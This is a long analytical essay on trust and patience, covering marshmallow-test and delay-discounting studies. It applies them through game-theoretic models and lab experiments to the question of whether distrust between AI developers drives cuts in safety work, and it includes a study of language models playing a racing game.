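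Children who heard the promise waited 403 seconds on average, while those who heard that he might eat waited 229. Among the 48 children who had no interruptions, such as a sibling or a frozen screen, the averages were 451 and 220 seconds. Only 18 of the 66 children lasted the full ten minutes. The promise helped the younger children do so but made no clear difference for the older ones.

Nothing bound the boy to his promise, and the children knew nothing about his record. But the experiment doesn't show that the promise itself made children more patient, because the comparison group heard something close to a warning. Koomen and colleagues argue that young children hear "I think" as "maybe", but a child in that group who took the boy at his word would have expected him to eat the cookie and ruin her chances. A third group whose partner said nothing about his plans would have shown whether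 the promise increased patience or the warning reduced it.

The game also differs from a race in an important way, because a child who eats early spoils her partner's reward but gains no advantage over him. A lab that speeds up while others wait may take the lead.

### Adults and untrustworthy payers

Adults also discount a reward more when they distrust the person offering it. In her thesis, Michaelson asked 78 American adults to read about three fictional people, one trustworthy, one untrustworthy and one neutral. The participants then imagined each person offering them a choice, such as $40 now or $65 in 70 days. They chose the later payment less often when the untrustworthy person offered it.

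Someone who reads about all three characters could guess what the researcher wants to find, so Michaelson ran a second experiment in which each participant read about only one. Participants also saw a computer-generated face to match the character, and chose between $5 now and a larger sum up to 150 days later. Among the 138 people whose answers she analysed, those dealing with the untrustworthy character again discounted later payments more steeply. Those dealing with the trustworthy character discounted them no less steeply than those dealing with the neutral one.

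That asymmetry appeared in both experiments, which used imaginary money. A bad character reduced people's willingness to wait more than a good character increased it, and in the second experiment a good character did not detectably increase it. If the same is true of children, most of the gap Kidd's team found may come from the broken promises. It would also mean that a record of bad faith does more damage than an equally strong record of good faith can repair, though Michaelson did not test whether people change their minds about someone after new evidence.

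She then looked for the same connection without telling people anything about the payer. If distrust is a major reason for everyday impatience, more trusting people should also be more patient. Her measures of trust included questionnaires and a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send to a partner, who receives triple that amount and may return some of it. Among 58 adults, none of these measures predicted how steeply people discounted later rewards.

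This null result is weak evidence. Michaelson started with 120 people and excluded more than half, mostly because they misunderstood the trust game. Her measures of trust were mostly inconsistent with one another, so some may not have measured trust. The questions about money also no longer mentioned a person who would pay it, and a participant who distrusts people may still expect a payment to arrive when no payer is mentioned. Earlier researchers had found that less cooperative players in a trust game were also more impulsive, and Pesch and Koenig cite a study in which children with a more trusting view of others waited longer for treats.

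Even a clear correlation between trust and patience could arise because impatience makes people less trusting, rather than the other way round. Trusting someone often means giving something up now in the hope that they will return the favour later, so an impatient person has less to gain from it. *Temporal discounting mediates the relationship between socio-economic status and social trust* proposes that poorer people discount the future more steeply and trust others less as a result. Experiments that assign people to a reliable or unreliable partner are better evidence for the claim about AI developers because the researchers set the partner's reliability before measuring whether people wait.

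### Whether waiting predicts success is a different question

In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) tested the more famous finding that children who wait longer do better later in life, not whether trust affects waiting. People who have heard that the marshmallow test "failed to replicate" are usually thinking of this study.

That finding came from very few children. Mischel's colleagues had tested more than 600 preschoolers but could later contact only 185 of them. They found the connection only among those who had waited with the treat in view and without advice on how to wait. For 35 of these children, the researchers had scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The correlation between waiting time and scores was 0.57 for mathematics and 0.42 for the verbal section, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no connection.

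Watts and his co-authors used records from a long-running American study that gave a seven-minute version of the test to children aged four and a half. Their sample contained 918 children, but they focused on the 552 whose mothers had not finished college, partly because 68% of the others had waited the full seven minutes, which left little variation to study. Each extra minute of waiting was associated with school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15. The correlation was 0.28, according to Collins, or roughly half to two-thirds of the original figures.

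The link between waiting time and later achievement shrank by a further two-thirds in comparisons of children with similar family backgrounds, homes and early cognitive ability. Most of the remaining difference in achievement was between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who did not. Waiting time had little connection with behaviour problems at age 15.

Falk, Kosse and Pinger, however, reanalysed the data and argued that the new results largely confirmed Mischel's (Medical Xpress, 2019). Collins made a similar case, pointing out that the original researchers had warned that such a small sample could exaggerate the connection and had never called waiting the best predictor of success. Even if family background predicts achievement better, the test can still be a useful sign of which children will do well, but it becomes doubtful that teaching a child to wait will improve her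 life.

*Same Data Set, Different Conclusions* (Michaelson and Munakata, 2020) analysed the same records according to a plan registered in advance. Waiting predicted three of the five outcomes examined. Children who waited longer had fewer behaviour problems in adolescence, which Watts and colleagues had not found. Michaelson and Munakata also found that social support in a child's life explained this connection better than self-control did. They suggest that the test predicts later outcomes because it partly reflects a child's early environment.

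This would make sense if children with dependable adults around them learn both that waiting pays off and how to get on with other people. It fits Kidd's idea but doesn't confirm it, because social support covers much more than kept promises, and nobody assigned the children to supportive or unsupportive homes.

Researchers have since followed 702 participants from the same study to age 26. Silicon Canals reports that those who had waited longer as children tended to have somewhat more education and a lower body mass index. After researchers adjusted for childhood circumstances, almost all the links between waiting and adult achievement, health and behaviour were too weak to distinguish from chance. These results weaken the case for using the marshmallow test to predict a child's future, but they are not evidence about whether a broken promise makes a child eat the marshmallow sooner.

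### What self-control still explains

Kidd and her co-authors cautioned that their results did not make self-control irrelevant. Five of the 14 children in their reliable group ate the marshmallow before the time was up, although they had seen the adult keep the same two promises that the other nine had seen kept. Some may have begun with less trust in adults, but some probably just found it hard to wait.

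Age also made a difference in Pesch and Koenig's experiment. After allowing for how the adult had behaved, four-year-olds waited nearly 11 minutes on average and three-year-olds under eight, as we would expect if self-control grows as children mature. Kidd's team found no clear effect of age, but they tested far fewer children. But Michaelson cites a study in which preschoolers' ability to control their attention and impulses improved between the ages of two and four, while their choices between smaller and larger rewards did not change. Training programmes that improved this ability in older children did not make them more willing to wait either.

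Hiding the treat gives clearer evidence for self-control, because it makes waiting easier without changing what the adult has promised or how reliable she is. In Mischel's experiments, hiding the treat lengthened the average wait by 3.75 minutes, and suggesting that children think about the larger reward added 2.53 minutes. Children also invent their own methods. In Kidd's experiment, some sang, danced in their seats or pretended to nap, and one boy grabbed the marshmallow and sat on it.

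Kidd and colleagues noted that the nine-minute effect of reliability was larger than either of Mischel's effects, and suggested that a child's beliefs matter at least as much as self-control. Later experiments weaken the case for this. Pesch and Koenig found that children who had received what the adult promised waited just over three minutes longer than children who had received an apology, a difference slightly smaller than the effect of hiding the treat.

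The effect of each cause may also depend on the other. A child who is sure that the adult will return with nothing has no reason to wait, however strong her self-control, so hiding the marshmallow should make little difference to her, though a child who trusts the adult completely may still need it hidden. Comparing averages from different experiments cannot reveal this. A researcher would need to vary both in one experiment, hiding the marshmallow from half of the children who had seen promises kept and half of those who had seen them broken.

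## When distrust of a rival makes cutting safety the best choice

An AI developer that holds back is relying on competitors who gain from its restraint, whereas the child in a marshmallow test relies on an adult who gains nothing from the wait. If a lab spends six extra months on testing because a rival has promised to do the same, the rival can break its promise and use those months to win the lab's customers. Even if the rival has kept every promise so far, the lab has reason to doubt it, because the earlier promises may have been easier to keep.

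Unlike a child, who decides alone how long to wait, a chief executive who trusts a rival must still persuade directors and investors, who may trust the rival less or want their money sooner. Employees may instead press for caution, since many care about the social effects of what they build. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, but they warn that treating companies this way can help make the assumption true.

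The benefits differ too, because the child who waits gets the whole second marshmallow, while much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people outside the company. The lab that valued joint restraint at twenty times its own sacrifice needed only 5% trust in its rivals. But if 95% of that value goes to outsiders and the lab ignores them, its own share only equals its sacrifice. It would then gain nothing by holding back, and would cut safety even if it were certain its rivals would keep their word.

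### How much trust each game requires

Suppose two labs each decide whether to keep up their safety work or cut it, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. The made-up numbers below show how good each result is for one lab, and the other lab faces the same numbers.

| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep up safety work | 4 | 3 |
| This lab keeps it up, the rival cuts | 0 | 0 |
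| This lab cuts, the rival keeps it up | 3 | 5 |
| Both cut | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the lab's estimate of the chance that its rival will keep up safety work. In the assurance game, keeping up safety work is worth 4p on average, and cutting it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping it up is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. A lab that puts the chance at 60% will therefore cut. If both labs do so, each gets 2, although each would get 4 if they trusted each other enough to keep up safety work.

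In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping up safety work is worth 3p and cutting it is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Cutting is therefore better by 1 + p at every level of trust. This advantage grows with trust, because a lab gains most by cutting when its rival is certain not to cut.

The claim about AI developers therefore depends on which game they are in, which can depend on how far ahead they look. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs for a single round form a deadlock, since two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. But unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each before accounting for that risk. If the risk exceeds about 13%, both would be better off safe.

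From their rule that a company should cooperate when it expects to do better that way, Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation in any of these games. One is trust itself, and the other four are the payoffs:

- a larger gain when both cooperate
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone
- a smaller gain from defecting alone
- a worse result when both defect

In the assurance game above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of safety lowers the trust a lab needs from two thirds to one half. For example, customers who pay more for safe products reduce the loss from being careful alone, and liability for accidents reduces the gain from being careless alone. A close race raises the trust needed, because a small cut in safety may be enough to take the lead.

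Promises matter in this account because they can change p. Trust can also collapse quickly. Suppose each lab's trust in the other is 75%, and a news report lowers one lab's trust to 60%. That lab will now cut its safety work, and if the rival knows this, it should expect the cut and make one too. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, which can keep a misreading from starting a cycle of distrust. They admit that dividing conduct into cooperating and defecting is too simple. A company may spend too little on safety without meaning to, and when an agreement is vague, rivals may be unable to tell whether the company has broken it.

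### When the same labs meet again

Labs release new models repeatedly, so if one lab cuts safety now, others may respond later. Suppose two labs play the prisoner's dilemma above in every round, and each keeps up its safety work until the other cuts its own, then cuts permanently. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

Let w be the weight a lab puts on the next round compared with this one. If it never cuts, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 / (1 − w) in total. If it cuts now, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w / (1 − w). Keeping up safety work is at least as good if

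w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what the lab gains by cutting safety today, and the bottom is the difference between its payoff when it cuts alone and its payoff when both labs cut.

A lab that discounts the next round only slightly, at w = 0.9, easily passes this test if it expects the contest to continue. But one lab may go bankrupt, or get so far ahead that it no longer fears retaliation. If the contest has a chance h of ending in each round, the weight on the next round falls to 0.9 × (1 − h), and cooperation fails once h exceeds about 44%.

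Now suppose a lab no longer knows whether its rival plays the grim trigger, cooperating only as long as the lab does, or always cuts safety. With w at 0.9 and no risk of the relationship ending, a lab's total payoff is 30 if both use the trigger, 10 if both always cut, 14 if it always cuts against a trigger player, and 9 if it uses the trigger against a rival that always cuts. These payoffs make an assurance game, like the stag hunt, so the best choice again depends on trust. Very little trust is needed, because the lab does better by starting with cooperation if it sees more than a one-in-17 chance, or about 6%, that the rival is using the trigger. If the relationship has a one-in-three chance of ending each round, that threshold rises to 50%.

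Labs that expect to compete for many years should be willing to try cooperating even with rivals they trust very little, since they lose only one round if it fails. This is a problem for the claim that distrust explains cuts in safety. But the argument holds only if labs notice a breach quickly and believe that no single round will decide the contest. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress in AI would make the contest more like a game played once. A lab that thinks the next model could give its owner a lasting lead has much less reason to fear retaliation.

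### A dilemma or a test of trust?

Researchers disagree over which game best describes a race between countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents it as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while the other continues always becomes less secure. Both countries therefore reduce safety to the lowest workable level. But this definition leaves out any catastrophe that would hurt both countries, and the risk of one is the main reason they might want to slow down.

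In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) focus on that danger and reach the opposite conclusion. If a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, threatens both countries, each would rather show restraint as long as the other does. This is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. They argue that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race.

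*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same two countries could be in either game. Each country chooses once between racing and pausing. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI and both countries suffer, while a country that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe. Which game they are in depends on how bad the catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of a safe win.

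For two equally capable countries, with nothing for the loser and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built and what it would take, their formulas give these ranges:

| Cost of a catastrophe, in safe wins | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the other country does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Do the same as the other country |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other country does |

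A believable promise changes something only in the middle range. If the loser would still get 30% of the value of a safe win, that range runs from about 0.8 to 5.9, so trust starts to help at a lower level of danger.

Unequal countries can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 95% of the time if both pause. By the same formulas, pausing is always its best choice, while the country behind races unless a catastrophe would be more than about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader pauses even though it knows its rival will not, so distrust does not explain either country's choice.

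In the model, both countries agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, but a company may judge this differently. Askell and colleagues note that a company may give too little weight to the worst accidents if its losses are limited to what it can pay. A company that does so could always choose to race, even if its government's choice would depend on its trust in the rival.

### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

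*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model does not include promises between them. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some ceiling, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

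A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it does not care who wins.

Armstrong and his co-authors compared three levels of knowledge about the teams' capabilities. With the ceiling on capability set at 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

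| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge raises the danger because teams can see when cutting safety will help them win. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can only guess that a small cut will slightly improve its chances. If it knows it is just behind the leader, it also knows a small cut will put it in front. The leader must then cut its own safety to stay ahead, and the two keep cutting until the team behind would rather lose than take more risk.

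They stop cutting safety when the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.6. To overtake the leader, the team behind would have to reduce its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success that it values at 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3, so it has no reason to cut further. If the gap were half as large, the leader's safety level would be only 0.3.

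When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a disaster is likely only if even the strongest team is weak. This is usually safer than when teams also know each other's capabilities, but it can be more dangerous when both enmity between teams and the maximum possible capability are low.

The teams in this model cut safety even though they do not distrust one another and predict each other's choices correctly. Suppose the five teams in the table, knowing nothing about capabilities, all promised complete safety and believed each other. A team that then lowered its safety level by 0.01 would gain 0.005 from a better chance of winning and lose only 0.002 from the extra risk of disaster, so it would break its promise, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Trust could still help by making the teams less hostile, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest shared discoveries, joint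 projects and agreements for this purpose.

The finding about knowledge depends on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) instead modeled a contest in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. Teams that learn they are close together still cut safety sharply, but teams that learn they are far apart take more care. Unless small leads are very decisive, the added care outweighs the cuts, and it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. The researchers also allowed the loser's system to contribute to a disaster. The more it adds to the danger, the less careful the teams become, because each relies partly on the other's precautions.

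### Short races and long ones

Each team makes one choice in Armstrong's model, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds. Players earn a small benefit in each round and a large prize for finishing first. Players who ignore safety move faster but may lose everything they have earned. Players tend to copy whoever has done well rather than reason about their rivals.

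In a short race, the final prize matters most. If ignoring safety makes a player 1.5 times as fast, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones only when the risk of losing everything is above 33%. That threshold is 1 − 1/s, where s is the unsafe player's speed relative to a safe player's. But players who copy more successful players settle on safe behaviour only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they end up unsafe even though they would all do better by being safe.

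The 78% threshold is the risk at which safe and unsafe play are equally good against a rival who is as likely to be safe as not. The figures for other levels of trust use the same payoffs but leave out the small benefits from each round. When the risk is below 67%, a player does better by cutting safety even if the rival is certain to be safe. At a risk of 70%, playing safe is better only if the player thinks the rival is more than about 82% likely to do the same, and at a risk of 90%, that figure falls to about 18%. Most of the range in which players harm themselves by racing is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, where distrust is not the cause.

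In a long race, the benefits from each round matter more than the prize, and safe players usually do better. One type of player starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. This strategy doesn't change the thresholds in a short race, because an unsafe player can take the prize before retaliation does it much harm. In a long race, the strategy discourages players from ignoring safety unless the risk is low. The threat of retaliation can therefore stand in for a believable promise, but only if the race lasts long enough for players to retaliate.

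Adding more teams to a short race also makes it more likely that at least one will ignore safety and win, which widens the range in which teams end up worse off.

Han and colleagues also conclude that in some long races with a low risk of disaster, players are too careful and someone should encourage them to take more risks. They reach this conclusion because they measure social welfare as the average payoff to the players. They checked that their main results hold when a disaster also hurts the other players, but including the public's losses in the measure could justify much more caution.

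### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

A lab's willingness to cut safety may also depend on whether it is ahead or behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Both states receive a payoff of −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner of the race receives 0 and the loser receives between −1 and 0, depending on their enmity. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk.

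A state that is behind has reason to wait because it may catch up and its technology is still dangerous. It gambles instead of waiting only if losing would be very bad and its inferior version has a fair chance of winning anyway. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that under those conditions, the danger falls when the state catches up, because it can then achieve as much with less risk. If the states are less hostile or the one behind is too weak, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

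Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. When the risk is between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait, and above 20% the leader can wait too. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would stop waiting. Reducing the risk further would then make disaster less likely.

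Nobody makes promises in this model either, but at some levels of risk the game has more than one stable outcome, and the states refrain from the riskiest deployments only if each expects the other to refrain. Stafford and colleagues study the safest of these outcomes, which in effect assumes that the states already trust each other to refrain. Their figures are therefore best cases, and states that distrusted each other could do worse.

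Their results also depend on how the race ends. A state can win at any moment, and its chance of winning does not depend on how far ahead its rival is. If a large lead instead made the other side give up, the authors would expect the most corner-cutting when one side was close to giving up.

### Slowing down without an agreement

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without an agreement or a government to enforce one. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances independently at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

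The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research:

- When the danger is low, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, or keeping level with safety research. They are in a deadlock, and trust cannot help.
- When the danger is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- When the danger is high, pacing is still stable but endless racing is not, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

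In one of their examples from the middle range, a firm slightly ahead of its rival can race at once and earn 0.345 times its current profit. Or it can slow to the pace of safety research until the rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader then resumes racing too and earns 0.340. If the rival also slows down, the leader earns about 0.370 by the same formulas. Slowing down first is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will slow down too. The leader needs so little trust because it can see what the rival does and speed up again immediately.

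A grim trigger, under which both firms race forever once either breaks the safe pace, can also keep them to that pace. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. The safe pace is easier to sustain when firms are more patient or safety research is faster. But even if safety research advanced almost as fast as AI could, firms that expected each other to race might still race.

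But firms would need to agree about the danger. A firm whose managers believe a disaster is unlikely will behave as if it were in the low-danger case and race, however much it trusts its rival. The model also treats the speed of safety research as fixed, so it does not cover a firm that cuts its own safety research budget to go faster.

The firms may also be able to hide their progress. Labs often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell, and a rival may learn of a breach only when the new model comes out. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, but when the danger is high, it can last however long the delay is. In Armstrong's model, teams were safest when they knew nothing about one another, but they chose only once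 and could not respond to a breach. When firms can respond, seeing a rival's internal models early makes cheating less profitable for that rival.

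## What people do in experimental races and when they can make promises

In models of AI races, each side works out its best choice from the payoffs and what it expects the other to do. Real people may misread the payoffs, copy each other, or keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them. Experimenters can test whether they do by having people play the races as games for money.

### A race for a two-pound prize

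For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 finished, each playing a company racing against one anonymous competitor.

In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved the player's company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round also paid a few points: 1 each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 to the unsafe player and 0.6 to the safe one.

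Each unsafe choice a player made raised the risk that, if they won, a setback would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk, regardless of their choices. To calculate the winner's risk, the experimenters multiplied a maximum they had set by the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk.

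A single round is a deadlock, meaning that two players score more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. Over a whole race, however, two always-safe players expect more points than two always-unsafe players once the maximum risk of a setback passes about 13%. The safe players expect 59 points each, and the unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. If an always-unsafe player meets an always-safe one, the unsafe player expects 121.6 points multiplied by the same chance, and the safe player expects 5.4.

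We can use these payoffs to calculate how much trust a player needs if she must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe. The last column gives the share of actual choices from the second round onwards that were unsafe.

| Maximum risk | When always-safe play is the better choice | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | 64.0% |
| 60% | If the rival is more than 68% likely to be safe | 55.8% |
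| 90% | If the rival is more than 3% likely to be safe | 56.4% |

The players did not follow this arithmetic. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nearly removes the need for trust, but it had no detectable effect on their choices, although the experimenters' preregistered prediction was that it would make players choose the safe option more often. At a maximum risk of 10%, the unsafe option earns more whatever the rival does, yet more than a third of choices were still safe.

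People played unsafe more often at 10% than at the higher levels, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experimenters added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so some of the difference may come from who was playing. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they raced.

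The table also simplifies the game, because players could change course at any time. A player who was sure her rival would always play safe could play unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, playing unsafe once carries a 10% risk of a setback. So for safety to be the best choice in this race, a player needs some reason to fear retaliation as well as trust in her rival.

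### Copying the rival

The best predictor of a player's choice was her rival's previous move. The researchers estimate that a player who would play unsafe half the time after a safe move would do so about 70% of the time after an unsafe one.

This is what we would expect if an unsafe move lowered her estimate of the rival's reliability, as a broken promise would. But she might instead be punishing him, or have noticed that copying him earns her more points. An unsafe choice earns 1.4 points more than a safe one in every round, whatever the rival does. A player who has fallen half a step behind can collect those points by matching her rival's unsafe moves, and she never faces the setback because she never catches up.

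Separating these explanations requires knowing what players expected of their rivals. The experimenters asked about this only after the race, in a free-text question, and did not analyse the replies. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether beliefs about the rival predicted unsafe play.

It is also unclear how much players copied each other. A habitually unsafe player can drive her rival to unsafe play, and her own next unsafe move then looks like copying. When the researchers allowed each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, the estimated effect of the rival's last move fell by more than half and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. They found the copying while exploring the data, after their original predictions had failed, so confirming it requires a new experiment.

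The evidence on race position is even weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The experiment therefore adds little evidence that labs take more risks when they fall behind, though they may well do so.

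### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had copies of seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same racing game against each other, and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

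GPT-5.4-nano's average rate of unsafe play, 54%, was the closest to people's, but its choices followed a different pattern. The researchers trained a program to predict each player's next choice from five facts, including the level of risk and the rival's last move. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in the predictions for people, 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. Although Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, it played unsafe only 22% of the time. Claude Opus 5 came closest to following the payoffs, playing unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

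People also varied far more than any one model. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People played all eleven, while nearly every race by the two Claude models fell into two of them. Simulating an industry with copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety among human players, and probably among companies.

Because the rules were the same for everyone, the study is a reason not to infer a player's motives from the payoffs. It offers little evidence about why people race. Telling a model that it was cautious or bold changed its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to their play. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected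 payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models they compared with people, and they warn against treating any of these models as stand-ins for human participants.

### When defection has a future cost

Economists have much more data on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which they can vary how much trust cooperation requires. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. In most of the experiments, each round that a pair played had a fixed chance of being followed by another, so they didn't know when the game would end. Players then began a new game, so they could learn from experience.

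For one set of payoffs, the data imply these rates of cooperation in the opening round:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

People gave little weight to the future in their first game. By the fifteenth, most cooperated if they expected to play together for a long time, and most did not otherwise. The threat of retaliation works roughly as the theory of repeated games predicts, but people had to learn to respond to it by playing. The threat also depends on players not knowing which round will be the last. When they do know, cooperation tends to collapse as that round approaches, which is a bad sign if labs believe their race has a finish line.

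Dal Bó and Fréchette also calculated each game's trust threshold, which is how likely a player must think it is that her partner is using the grim trigger before she should use it too. The same calculation gave one in 17 for two labs that expect to keep meeting. In games with a threshold of 50% or lower, 56% of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game, compared with 16% in games where the threshold was higher or no amount of trust was enough.

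Even a fairly low trust threshold discouraged many people from cooperating. In one game, players needed only about 5% trust, and 86% of them cooperated. In two others with the same chance of another round, the thresholds were about 29% and 35%, and only about a third cooperated. Defecting was reasonable in those two games because, with a third of players cooperating, it was about as good a bet as cooperating.

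People cooperated less when they stood to lose more by cooperating while their partner defected. Someone certain that her partner will cooperate can ignore this loss, so the result suggests that doubt about a partner makes people defect. If the loss grows by as much as each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting, cooperation in the opening round falls by about 6 percentage points in the first game and 8 in the seventh. Because the experimenters chose the payoffs, this is better evidence for the effect of doubt than the copying in the AI race.

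Doubt does not explain all of the defection. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots, which have no hidden motives. Some players still made errors, and cognitive ability helped predict who did. Others kept leaning towards cooperation, which was associated with personality and attitudes rather than ability. Some of what looks like trust or distrust between human players is probably habit or confusion.

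### When people can talk first

The players in the AI race could not send each other messages, so they could not make promises. In practice, promises make a large difference in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, although in theory they should make none, since they are not binding and a player gains by breaking them. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of experiments from 1958 to 1992, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by more than 45 percentage points in games played once and by about 40 in repeated games.

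Across 45 results from this line of research, communication had an average effect of about one standard deviation, which psychologists consider large. The effect was about 1.2 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but under 0.5 for written messages. A safety pledge on a company's website is closer to a written message, although the heads of the leading labs also meet.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied promises in a game much like the two fishers' lake. Each player divides tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that yields less per token as the group puts more in. Everyone does best if everyone holds back, but each player gains by putting in a little more. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports that groups that could not communicate earned 37% of the maximum gain from the resource when each player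 had ten tokens. With 25 tokens each, they earned minus 3%, so they would have done better to leave the resource alone.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared what happened when players could make agreements, punish one another with fines, or do both. Nobody outside the group enforced anything, and players had to pay to fine one another.

In the harder version of the game, groups that talked once before playing earned a little over half of the maximum, and groups that could talk before every round earned about three quarters. Groups that could fine each other but not talk used fines so heavily that, after paying for them, they kept less than a tenth. Groups that talked and chose to allow fines did best, keeping about nine tenths. They needed few fines because most players kept their agreements. But groups that choose to allow fines may be more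 cooperative to begin with.

Later work by Ostrom and others, using a computer game in which players harvested tokens, also found that communication matters more than penalties, judging by the headline of *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Punishment seems to work best when people have first agreed on what to punish.

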